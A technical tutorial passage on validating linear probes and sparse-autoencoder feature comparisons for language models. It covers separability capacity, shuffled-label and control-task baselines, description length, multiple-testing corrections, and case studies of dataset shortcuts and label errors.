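With enough dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any training set, whatever the labels mean. A set of p examples, treated as points in N dimensions, can be divided into two classes in 2ᵖ ways. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the exact number of these divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can produce, provided the points are in general position, meaning that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent.

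Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both labels if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny movement of that boundary puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that allow both is the count for the old points in N − 1 dimensions. This gives C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and repeating the step leads to

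C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (p − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to N − 1]

A probe with an offset b behaves as if it had one more dimension. For four points in a plane, N is therefore 3, and the probe can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot separate are those that put each pair of opposite corners in its own class.

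When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the count is 2ᵖ, so every labelling is separable. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can therefore fit random labels for 1,024 examples. At p = 2N, exactly half of the labellings are separable. Cover (1964) showed in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* that when N is large, the separable share drops from nearly all to nearly none around p = 2N, so a linear classifier has a capacity of two random examples per weight.

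Cover also showed that with fewer training examples than dimensions, fitting them never determines the class of a new example, because some of the separating boundaries put it in one class and some put it in the other. This analysis assumes random labels. Examples from real classes cluster, which is why a probe trained on 1,024 examples can still classify new ones well.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tested how often classes are perfectly separable. They fitted a linear classifier, with almost no penalty on its weights, to activations from each of 28 layers on six datasets of human-written text. It classified every training example correctly in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset. The researchers treat this count as a rough diagnostic because some fits did not converge. The true count may be higher but not lower, since an unfinished fit can miss a separating boundary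 that exists. One dataset, of common claims, was separable in 24 of the 28 layers, yet their tuned probe reached only 72 to 75 percent accuracy on held-out claims at its best layer, depending on the language model.

Perfect separation of the training data is less likely to happen by chance when the probe has few inputs. Suppose 1,024 examples have random labels and a researcher may pick any 16 of an SAE's 131,072 features. Multiplying Cover's share by the number of possible choices puts the chance that any of them separates the examples perfectly below 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Luck could therefore be ruled out as the explanation for such a result, but the probe might still be relying on a shortcut in the dataset.

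### Held-out data and shuffled labels

Testing a probe on held-out data guards against mistaking memorised examples for a general difference between the classes, but only if the held-out examples are new. If messages by one author appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can do well by recognising the author. Assigning whole groups, such as all the messages by one author, to either the training set or the test set prevents this.

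Grouping can change the conclusions of a comparison. Gao and colleagues found that their logistic probe beat a more complex method, xRFM, by 1.94 percentage points in their main tests on a dataset of factual statements. The lead shrank to 0.01 points when they kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the split. Even a careful split has the biases of the whole dataset on both sides, so exposing a shortcut usually requires data from other sources.

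To check the procedure, the researcher randomly shuffles the labels across examples, repeats every step, including feature selection and tuning, and records the test AUC. Over many shuffles, the average should be close to 0.5. A higher average means information about the test labels is leaking into training, for example because the researcher selected features using all the examples. The spread of the shuffled scores also shows how high a score can get by chance.

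In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, probes for a parity task were at least 99.97 percent accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent. The shuffling moved each sequence's labels as a block, which kept the pattern within sequences. Shuffling labels one by one would have destroyed that pattern and made the control too easy to beat.

A shuffled-label test cannot detect a shortcut. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including the format of the problems, so a probe that uses only the format still scores higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones. The probe that classified reasoning modes perfectly passed this test, as none of 5,000 shuffles matched its score (p < 0.0002).

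A more targeted control shuffles labels only among examples that share a suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it on probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch them in elsewhere. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control shuffled labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but broke any other. All 50 real probes still scored higher than their controls, so position could not explain the whole score. The average AUC difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

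The same method works for language, length or final punctuation, provided that some examples with the same cue have different labels. If all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, shuffling labels within each language changes nothing. The control then matches the real probe exactly, as it should, because it is impossible to tell from this dataset whether the probe separates code from prose or Spanish from English.

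### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe may learn a task itself instead of reading an answer already present in the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

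Unlike shuffled labels, these random tags carry over to the test set, because most test words also appear in training. A probe that memorises words will therefore do well on held-out text. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
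|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task the probes were almost equally accurate, but the unrestricted neural network could have got much of its accuracy by memorising words. Restricting either probe made it more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

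Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read from it, rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

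In many SAE studies the labels apply to whole texts, which rarely repeat, so researchers have to assign the random labels to something else that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives each position in the reasoning its own fixed random label. A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on topic or source could likewise give each topic or source a fixed random label.

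A probe trained on a biased dataset can be highly selective and still use a shortcut. For example, a probe that detects the language of a text instead of its subject can be highly selective because it does not need to memorise individual words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as an indication that the representation encodes the target property, which is too strong a conclusion when the dataset is biased.

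Using control tasks to measure the probe itself also assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe and not from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption after testing a method that probes a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which made it look like the least selective method. Another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on word identity, which a representation may make easy to read, so control accuracy reflects both the probe and the representation.

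Selectivity can also count against a probe that finds real non-linear structure. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on. After tuning for selectivity, a neural network with two hidden layers was the most accurate, at 92.8 percent against 91.0 for their linear-style probe, but its selectivity was lower (3.0 against 7.9). A neural network may read more real structure and also memorise more words, and its selectivity falls if the gain from memorising is larger. Lower selectivity alone therefore doesn't establish that a non-linear probe picks up spurious correlations, although *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which measures selectivity in newer language models, treats it as a sign of that.

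### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, object that differences in accuracy depend too much on the probe's settings. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, which represents words without context, a neural-network probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 percent). This happened in eight of the ten probe settings they tried. Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing settings that maximise selectivity, but Voita and Titov note that ELMo's two upper layers then still score almost the same on the real task, at 97.3 and 97.0 percent.

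Their alternative measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In this setup, Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p(yᵢ) to the correct label yᵢ, sending that label takes −log₂ p(yᵢ) bits. A confident, correct prediction takes almost no bits, and a 50-50 guess takes one.

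Bob also needs the probe. In the online version of the method, Alice sends the first block of labels without any prediction, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses this probe to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ), summed over the later labels

where each probability comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 labels in two balanced classes. If the probe needs 100 labels before it can predict the rest at 0.2 bits each, the total is 100 + 180 = 280 bits. If it needs 500 labels to become equally good, the total is 500 + 100 = 600 bits. Both probes may end up with the same accuracy, but the first representation makes the distinction easier to learn.

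On the embedding layer, where accuracy had been higher for the random tags, the real tags took 173 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 302. On the next layer, they took 96 and 515. A second version of the method counts the probe's weights directly in the description length and removes neurons the probe does not need. It gave similar results, and the pruned probes were much smaller for the real tags. Description length also ranked ELMo's two upper layers consistently across random seeds, while their ranking by accuracy changed with the seed.

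The online version suits SAE probes because it needs only an ordinary logistic regression trained on growing portions of the data. It can distinguish a pattern that the probe learns easily from one it has to memorise. But shortcuts are often the easiest patterns to learn. If every positive text ends in a full stop and no negative one does, a probe may need only a few examples to learn the rule, and the description length will be very short.

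### Untrained networks and random features

A probe can score highly even without training the network, because the classes may already be easy to separate in the input. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network tests this. Alain and Bengio found that passing handwritten digits through the random layers of an untrained image network cut a probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a probe on it labeled parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 96.6 percent for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

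For an SAE probe, the comparison also requires an SAE trained on the untrained network's activations. Randomising the SAE's directions is a different control that tests the SAE instead of the network. A high score from the untrained network is useful to someone looking for shortcuts, because it suggests that something simple in the input, such as particular words or the last token, already separates the classes.

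A researcher can test whether the choice of features matters by refitting the probe on 16 features drawn at random from those that fire often enough to be useful, and repeating this many times. If the random sets score almost as well as the 16 features with the largest mean differences, the difference between the classes is probably spread over a large part of the SAE, as in the example of 100 weak features, and it would be a mistake to present those 16 as the explanation.

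Random directions with no refitting are a much weaker control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses them to check probes that distinguish prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations in WildChat. Random directions stayed near an AUC of 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the trained probes reached 0.7 or more. But random directions would score close to 0.5 even if the classes were very far apart. If the variation within each class is equal in all N dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/√N of the distance between the classes. With 4,096 dimensions, a distance of 10 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.16 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.54. The control shows that the trained direction separates the classes better than random ones do, but it could still be picking up a difference in style between MASK and WildChat.

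### Word counts

A bag-of-words classifier is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs in a text, and it uses no language model. Comparing a probe with this baseline helps avoid treating a high probe score as evidence that the network represents something abstract. If the baseline has an AUC of 0.98 and the SAE probe has 0.99, word counts can account for nearly all the separation. The words with the largest weights in the baseline are also candidates for a shortcut.

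Common software removes punctuation and capitalization before counting words, so if the texts in one class end in full stops, such a classifier would miss that obvious difference. Counting short sequences of characters, and adding the text's length and last character as inputs, covers more of the likely cues. Fitting a separate classifier on each simple cue also helps, because a high AUC from the last character alone would show that this cue separates the classes.

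An SAE probe and a word-count classifier can get the same score while using different information. If a text's subject and style both predict the label, the probe may use the subject while the word-count classifier uses the style. A low word-count score does not rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut can lie in word order or layout.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval helps readers avoid overinterpreting a small difference or a result from a small test set. Under the Gaussian model above, an AUC of 0.92 measured on 50 test examples per class has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.97. With 1,000 per class, it narrows to about 0.91 to 0.93. Two probes that score 0.92 and 0.94 on the smaller test set may be equally good.

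The bootstrap is a common way to compute the interval without assuming bell curves. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repetition allowed, recomputes the AUC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If several examples come from the same document or author, the researcher should draw whole documents or authors, because related examples carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The bootstrap fails on a perfect score, since every new draw is perfect too. A simple rule for that case is that after n independent examples with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 3 percent for 100 examples.

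A better way to compare two probes is to compute an interval for the difference between their scores on the same test examples or splits. For the grouped comparison with xRFM, Gao and colleagues averaged the six models within each of five random splits and computed the interval from the five differences. It ran from −0.59 to 0.61 percentage points, so either method could be slightly better. Such an interval accounts for which examples were drawn from a collection but not for how people assembled the collection, so a probe that relies entirely on a shortcut can have a very narrow interval.

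## Comparing how features fire in the two classes

To find out what separates two classes, a researcher can compare each feature's values in one class with its values in the other. The difference is the feature's class shift.

Most features are zero on most texts, so a shift between the classes can come from how often a feature fires, how large its values are when it fires, or both. The mean doesn't separate the two. For example, a feature that fires on 10 percent of texts with a value of 5 has a mean of 0.5, and so does one that fires on half of them with a value of 1.

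Text length alone can produce shifts. A feature that fires on 1 percent of tokens at random will fire somewhere in about 40 percent of 50-token texts and 87 percent of 200-token texts. If one class has longer texts, thousands of features will seem to be associated with that class. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reduced this problem by cutting all their texts into 64-token pieces.

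### Measures of a class shift

Let p₁ be a feature's firing rate in the positive class and p₀ its firing rate in the negative class. The simplest measures are the difference p₁ − p₀ and the ratio p₁/p₀, which both ignore how strongly the feature fires. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) prefers to ignore strength because nobody yet understands well what a feature's magnitude means.

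Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, rank features by the difference in their firing rates between the two classes. They tested the method on film descriptions of known genres and on chatbot answers written in known tones. A language model compared the five top-ranked features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for the films and 0.8 for the tones.

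We can miss rare features if we use the difference and overrate them if we use the ratio. A feature that fires on 3 of 1,000 positive texts and no negative ones has an infinite ratio, but three texts are very little evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a search that used a similar ratio, a concept's frequency among the tokens on which a feature fires, divided by the concept's overall frequency. Of the 600 features with the highest ratios, 191 had concepts that were too rare in the remaining data for a follow-up test.

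A compromise between the two is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) applies to firing rates:

J = H((p₁ + p₀)/2) − (H(p₁) + H(p₀))/2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the classes are the same size, J is how much you learn about a text's class, in bits, from knowing whether the feature fired. It runs from 0 to 1. Like the other two measures, it misses a feature that fires equally often in both classes but more strongly in one.

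The difference in means includes strength, but it depends on the feature's scale, which is why selecting probe inputs by mean difference favours features with large values. One remedy is to standardise each feature before comparing the classes, as *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) does. Another is Cohen's d, the main measure used by Ma and colleagues:

d = (m₁ − m₀)/s, with s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²)/(n₁ + n₀ − 2)

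Here m₁ and m₀ are the class means, s₁ and s₀ the standard deviations within each class, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of texts. A few very large values can inflate s₁ or s₀ and hide a consistent difference between the classes.

### The AUC of a single sparse feature

A single feature has an AUC too, with its value as the score and ties again counting as half. Because features are never negative, any text on which the feature fires ranks above any text on which it does not. A random pair therefore falls into one of four cases:

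| Case | Chance of the case | Chance that the positive text ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on both texts | p₁p₀ | A |
| Fires only on the positive text | p₁(1 − p₀) | 1 |
| Fires only on the negative text | (1 − p₁)p₀ | 0 |
| Fires on neither text | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₀) | ½ |

A is the AUC among texts on which the feature fires. Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives

AUC = p₁p₀A + p₁(1 − p₀) + ½(1 − p₁)(1 − p₀)

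which simplifies to

AUC = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀) + p₁p₀(A − ½)

The middle term depends only on how often the feature fires. The last term depends on how strongly it fires, and is tiny unless the feature fires often in both classes.

Take two invented features. Feature P fires on 12 percent of positive texts and 2 percent of negative ones. Feature Q fires on 90 percent and 26 percent. If each has the same value whenever it fires, then A is ½ and the measures are:

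| Measure | Feature P (12% against 2%) | Feature Q (90% against 26%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of firing rates | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Difference in firing rates | 10 points | 64 points |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.03 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Cohen's d | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.82 |

P has the higher ratio, but its AUC is close to chance because it does not fire on most texts in either class. Even if P always fired more strongly on positive texts than on negative ones (A = 1), its AUC would rise by only 0.001. The same change would raise Q's AUC from 0.82 to 0.94. Applied to the two values of d, the Gaussian formula from the previous section gives AUCs that are too high, 0.61 for P and 0.89 for Q.

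When P fires, it is still stronger evidence of the positive class than Q is. With classes of equal size, 86 percent of the texts on which P fires are positive, compared with 78 percent for Q. A rare formatting mark that occurs almost only in one class would, like P, have a high ratio but rank low by AUC. Someone looking for shortcuts should therefore check the features with the highest ratios as well as those with the highest AUCs, after setting a minimum number of texts on which a feature must fire.

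All these measures can miss a difference in the shape of the distribution. Suppose a feature equals 5 on every negative text, 1 on half of the positive texts and 9 on the other half. The firing rates and means are equal, d is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance does detect the difference. It is the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the shares of the two classes that lie at or below the threshold, here 0.5. It does not depend on the feature's scale, but it also ignores how far apart the values are. The Wasserstein distance measures that, as the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 4, in the feature's own units, so features with large values tend to score higher. A linear probe could not use the feature in this example on its own either, but the feature's distribution may point to two different sources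 within the positive class.

### Testing thousands of features at once

Features can match the labels by chance even in large samples. If 10,000 features would each fire on 5 percent of all texts in both classes, the firing rates of a few will still differ between the classes by 5 percentage points or more in samples of 500 texts per class.

A significance test gives each feature a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the classes did not really differ. For the AUC, the usual test is the Mann–Whitney rank test. Carlson shows that applying the usual 5 percent cut-off to every feature can produce mostly false discoveries. If 100 of 10,000 features truly differ and the test detects them all, it will also flag about 5 percent of the other 9,900, so about 83 percent of the 595 flagged features will be false discoveries.

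The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so with 10,000 features a cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5 percent, but it misses many real shifts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are false discoveries. For a target rate q, it sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most q·i/m, and keeps every feature up to that rank. With m = 10,000 and q = 0.1, it keeps 100 features only if the hundredth p-value is 0.001 or less.

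The basic Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. Carlson doubts that SAE features meet this condition, since they depend on one another in complicated ways. Carlson's alternative uses resampling to estimate that dependence and limits the chance of k or more false discoveries, where k is a small number such as 5.

Shuffling the labels, which also helps check a whole probe, is a simpler way to account for dependence between features. Each text keeps all its feature values, so the features stay as correlated as before. After each shuffle, the researcher recomputes every feature's shift and records the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, the researcher sets the cut-off for the real data at the value that only 5 percent of these maxima exceed.

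*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares each feature with a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, that imitates its correlations with the other features but has no further connection to the label. A logistic regression takes both as inputs, and a feature passes if its weight exceeds its knockoff's by enough. On a task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones, 129 of the 512 most active features in a small model's SAE passed at a target false discovery rate of 10 percent.

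The test does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious. It measures whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so a feature that duplicates another can fail even if it follows the label closely. The copies also come from a Gaussian model, a poor fit for values that are often exactly zero, so the 10 percent target is only approximate.

The most convincing way to confirm the selected features' shifts is to measure them again on a fresh sample. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts and made their later measurements on another 1,755. Shifts usually shrink in the new sample, because the largest shifts in the first sample were partly due to chance. Testing only the selected features also makes the Bonferroni correction less strict. With 20 features,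 p-values must be below 0.0025 instead of 0.000005.

In a very large dataset, almost any difference is statistically significant. With 100,000 texts per class, a difference between firing rates of 1.3 and 1.0 percent would pass even the strict Bonferroni cut-off, although the feature's AUC would be about 0.50. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference along with the p-value.

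### Reading a shifted feature

The comparison produces a list of feature indices, but the researcher still has to find out what each feature responds to. Reading the texts on which a feature fires most strongly is quick but can mislead. A feature that fires most strongly on legal contracts may also fire weakly on any numbered list, and if one class contains many lists, those weak firings may account for most of the feature's shift between classes. Reading random samples, from each class, of the texts on which the feature fires shows what usually triggers it.

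A language model can write the description of a feature. Jiang and colleagues gave a model ten random phrases on which a feature fired and ten on which it did not, and asked how the two sets differed. Descriptions from public collections often fit new data poorly, and some are wrong, so Carlson writes new ones from the dataset under study and scores them on held-out texts.

Researchers can also check a description without the SAE. When Jiang and colleagues compared answers from different chatbots, they wrote new descriptions for the 200 most shifted features and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then judged whether each answer had the hypothesized property. For example, the share of answers that clarified ambiguities was 20 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for other leading models. Because this step counts the property itself, the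 difference will usually disappear or be much smaller if the description is wrong.

The texts where the feature doesn't match the label are often the most useful to read. For feature Q, these are the 26 percent of negative texts where it fires and the 10 percent of positive texts where it doesn't. If those negative texts all share a layout with the positive class, the feature probably responds to the layout. If they seem to belong in the positive class, the labels may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset this way.

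### Four explanations for a shift

Suppose a shop sorts customer messages into complaints and enquiries, and four features fire more often on the complaints:

- A feature for expressions of disappointment detects the labelled concept itself.
- A feature for refunds detects a legitimate correlate. Asking for a refund is not what makes a message a complaint, but unhappy customers often want their money back, so the link should hold at other shops too.
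- A feature for the layout of a web form detects a trace of data collection. The shop gathered complaints through a form and enquiries by email, and the shift would vanish if both had arrived the same way.
- A feature for names of rivers reflects an accident of sampling. A few complaints happened to mention rivers, and another sample from the same shop would probably not repeat the pattern.

Whether a feature is a legitimate correlate or an artifact of how the data was collected depends on how people will use the classifier. The form's layout reliably identifies complaints as long as complaints come through the shop's form and enquiries come through its inbox. If the shop later moves enquiries to the same form, the classifier will label them as complaints.

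Statistical tests can show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't show which of the other explanations is right. Suppose the features for disappointment, refunds and form layout each fire on 60 percent of complaints and 15 percent of enquiries, always with the same value. All three then have the same ratio, AUC (0.725) and p-value, because these are computed from the same counts. The form layout feature may well have the largest shift in practice, since a web form looks the same every time while customers express disappointment in many different ways. A larger shift therefore isn't a sign that a feature represents the real concept.

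Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, an activation combines one stable cue, such as the word "wait", with a varied component spread thinly over many directions. An L1 penalty penalizes every active feature, so it tends to remove the many small values and keep the large one. The surviving share of the varied component shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Their model assumes a perfect set of directions and leaves out SAE training, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is.

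Their experiments suggest that it is common in at least one area. They looked for features that detect reasoning by comparing worked solutions with ordinary web text, using six language models in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each combination they took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, which researchers usually consider medium to large. They then inserted a few words associated with each feature into web text that contained no reasoning, which made between 45 and 90 percent of the features fire significantly more.

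That range includes small effects and uses each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting words. But in the same 14 combinations, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect. Ma and colleagues also examined 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. For every one, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that made the feature fire and reworded real reasoning so that the feature stopped firing. Their criteria for a reasoning feature were strict, and reasoning might be spread over many features. Still, the size of the shift did not separate features for reasoning from features for the phrases that accompany it.

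The size of a shift also doesn't show whether the language model uses the feature. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but they also prove that statistics such as class means and correlations do not in general determine the effect of an intervention.

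### Checks that can tell the explanations apart

*Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, treats features that predict a label as hypotheses for further study. One way to test a suspected shortcut is to match the two classes on the cue and check whether the difference in firing remains.

In the shop example, suppose 80 percent of complaints and 20 percent of enquiries came through the web form, and the rest came by email. A feature fires on 70 percent of form messages and 10 percent of emails, whatever their label. Its firing rate is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58 percent on complaints and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 22 percent on enquiries. The 36-point difference disappears when the researcher compares complaints with enquiries separately within form messages and within emails. A feature for disappointment should still fire at different rates on complaints and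 enquiries within both groups.

Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length in tokens. Without this matching, differences between the groups would have accounted for most of a typical probe's weight, and the probe would largely have contrasted answers and lengths.

Matching can only rule out cues that the researcher has thought of, so a shift that remains after matching may come from another cue. Matching also requires examples of both classes with the same cue, as does shuffling labels within a cue, and benchmarks assembled from several datasets often lack such examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) points out that if a dataset contains only malicious or only harmless prompts, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label.

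If matching on a cue removes a feature's shift, the feature follows that cue, but the cue may or may not be a shortcut. Matching on refund requests would remove the refund feature's shift, just as matching on form layout removes the layout feature's. Telling a legitimate correlate from an artifact of data collection requires checking how each class entered the dataset: where the texts came from and when, which software exported and cleaned them, what the writers were told to write, and who assigned the labels. In a large collection of web text, Jiang and colleagues found that features for questions and answers tended to fire on the same texts as features for software. They read those texts and traced them to a single source, the StackExchange forums.

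Once the researcher has a guess about the cue, they can often count it in each class with a few lines of code. The counts show whether the cue is more common in one class, even if the feature's description is wrong.

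## Documented cases of dataset bias found through features

Since 2024, researchers have used SAE features to audit datasets of biology questions, news headlines, example sentences and human votes. Most of these audits found a real fault in the data, but in several cases a simpler method found the same fault.

### Academic formatting in biology prompts

Bricken and colleagues reported the earliest of these cases in October 2024. They had trained a classifier for harmful questions about bioweapons on prompts written by a language model. To see what the classifier relied on, they read the prompts that activated its most important features. One feature with a large negative weight, which pushed the score towards "harmless", activated on instructions about academic formatting, which have no bearing on whether an answer's content is dangerous.

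The researchers then found that the feature fired on 10 to 15 percent of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and that a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. The cue predicted the label in the training data, which explains why the classifier learned it.

Next they set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on these three synthetic datasets but not on two others, and it hardly changed on prompts written by people. Removing a shortcut lowers the score on any test set that shares the bias, so the drops suggest that several of the synthetic datasets contained the same accidental link. The result on human prompts is more informative because it suggests that the shortcut did not help outside the synthetic data.

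Text that triggered the feature also shifted the scores of a classifier trained on raw activations, so both classifiers had learned the cue. The cue was harder to identify from the raw activations. When the researchers read the examples associated with the largest weights of the raw-activation classifier, they found a different cue, which had much less influence. But this was a weak baseline, because single entries of an activation rarely mean anything on their own. A fairer baseline would run the whole classifier over a large body of text and examine the highest-scoring passages.

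### Full stops in human and AI text

One of the 113 datasets used by Kantamneni and colleagues contains texts written by people and texts written by ChatGPT-3.5. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The feature fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, although a language model had described it as responding to statistical or numerical data.

The researchers confirmed the bias by counting which tokens ended the texts. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A trailing space probably comes from how someone copied or cut the texts, and has little to do with how people write. The probes were especially exposed to this difference because they read only the last token. Trimming the endings and testing again would show how much of a probe's score depends on them.

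The researchers then ran the raw-activation probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation, such as a full stop next to a closing quotation mark. An ordinary probe would therefore have raised the same suspicion without an SAE. So would a table of the last characters in each class, which doesn't require a language model.

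### Features with misleading descriptions

For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues also found the best single feature and had a language model describe it. Some of the descriptions seem to have little to do with the task:

| Task | AUC of the best feature | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|
| Was this headline published during the Obama administration? | 0.78 | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation |
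| Is this place in Italy? | 0.99 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Is this question about causes? | 0.95 | Questions, particularly those beginning with "Why?" |
| Is this news story on a given topic? (three tasks) | 0.99 | Mathematical or programming notation |

The researchers list the headline feature (exact AUC 0.782) as "potentially spurious" but report no check of the cue, so the case is unconfirmed. Headlines from those years may contain more numbers because of how they were collected. Some of the numbers may be years, which would be legitimate evidence of when a headline appeared. Or the feature's description may be wrong, as it was for the punctuation feature, which was also supposed to respond to numbers. Counting the digits in both classes would show whether the cue exists.

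The feature for Italy has an AUC of 0.99, so it must respond to something Italian even though its description is far off. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the description, not the data. They also list the "Why?" feature as potentially spurious, but asking why is nearly the same as asking about a cause, so the feature looks more like a legitimate correlate.

The news stories are the most serious case in the table. The same feature identified three different topics almost perfectly, which a feature for mathematical notation would be very unlikely to do. It also had an AUC of 1 on a dataset that labels texts as short or not short. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the feature separated the stories by length. Three topics can't all be the longest or shortest in one collection, so the difference in length probably arose when someone assembled the three tasks. Comparing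 text lengths between the classes would have revealed the difference immediately.

### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

CoLA is a widely used collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature, from an SAE with about a million features, had an AUC of 0.76 for telling the two apart and seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences labeled grammatical on which it fired strongly, and these included "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco."

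To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote differed from the label on 25 percent of them. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, a panel of native speakers had disagreed with 13 percent of the labels. The true error rate is uncertain because people differ over borderline sentences and a language model's answer can depend on the wording of the question. If even 13 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge of grammar would match only 87 percent of them.

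The fault in CoLA is label error rather than a shortcut. The feature followed the concept itself, and many of its disagreements with the labels were labeling mistakes. With a shortcut, the labels are right but the classifier predicts them from an irrelevant cue, so when the feature and the label disagree, the label is usually correct. A shortcut can be fixed by removing the cue or adding examples that break its link to the label. Fixing label error requires relabeling, and removing the feature would discard good evidence. The two faults can overlap if annotators make the same mistake whenever some cue is present, because the cue then predicts the incorrect labels.

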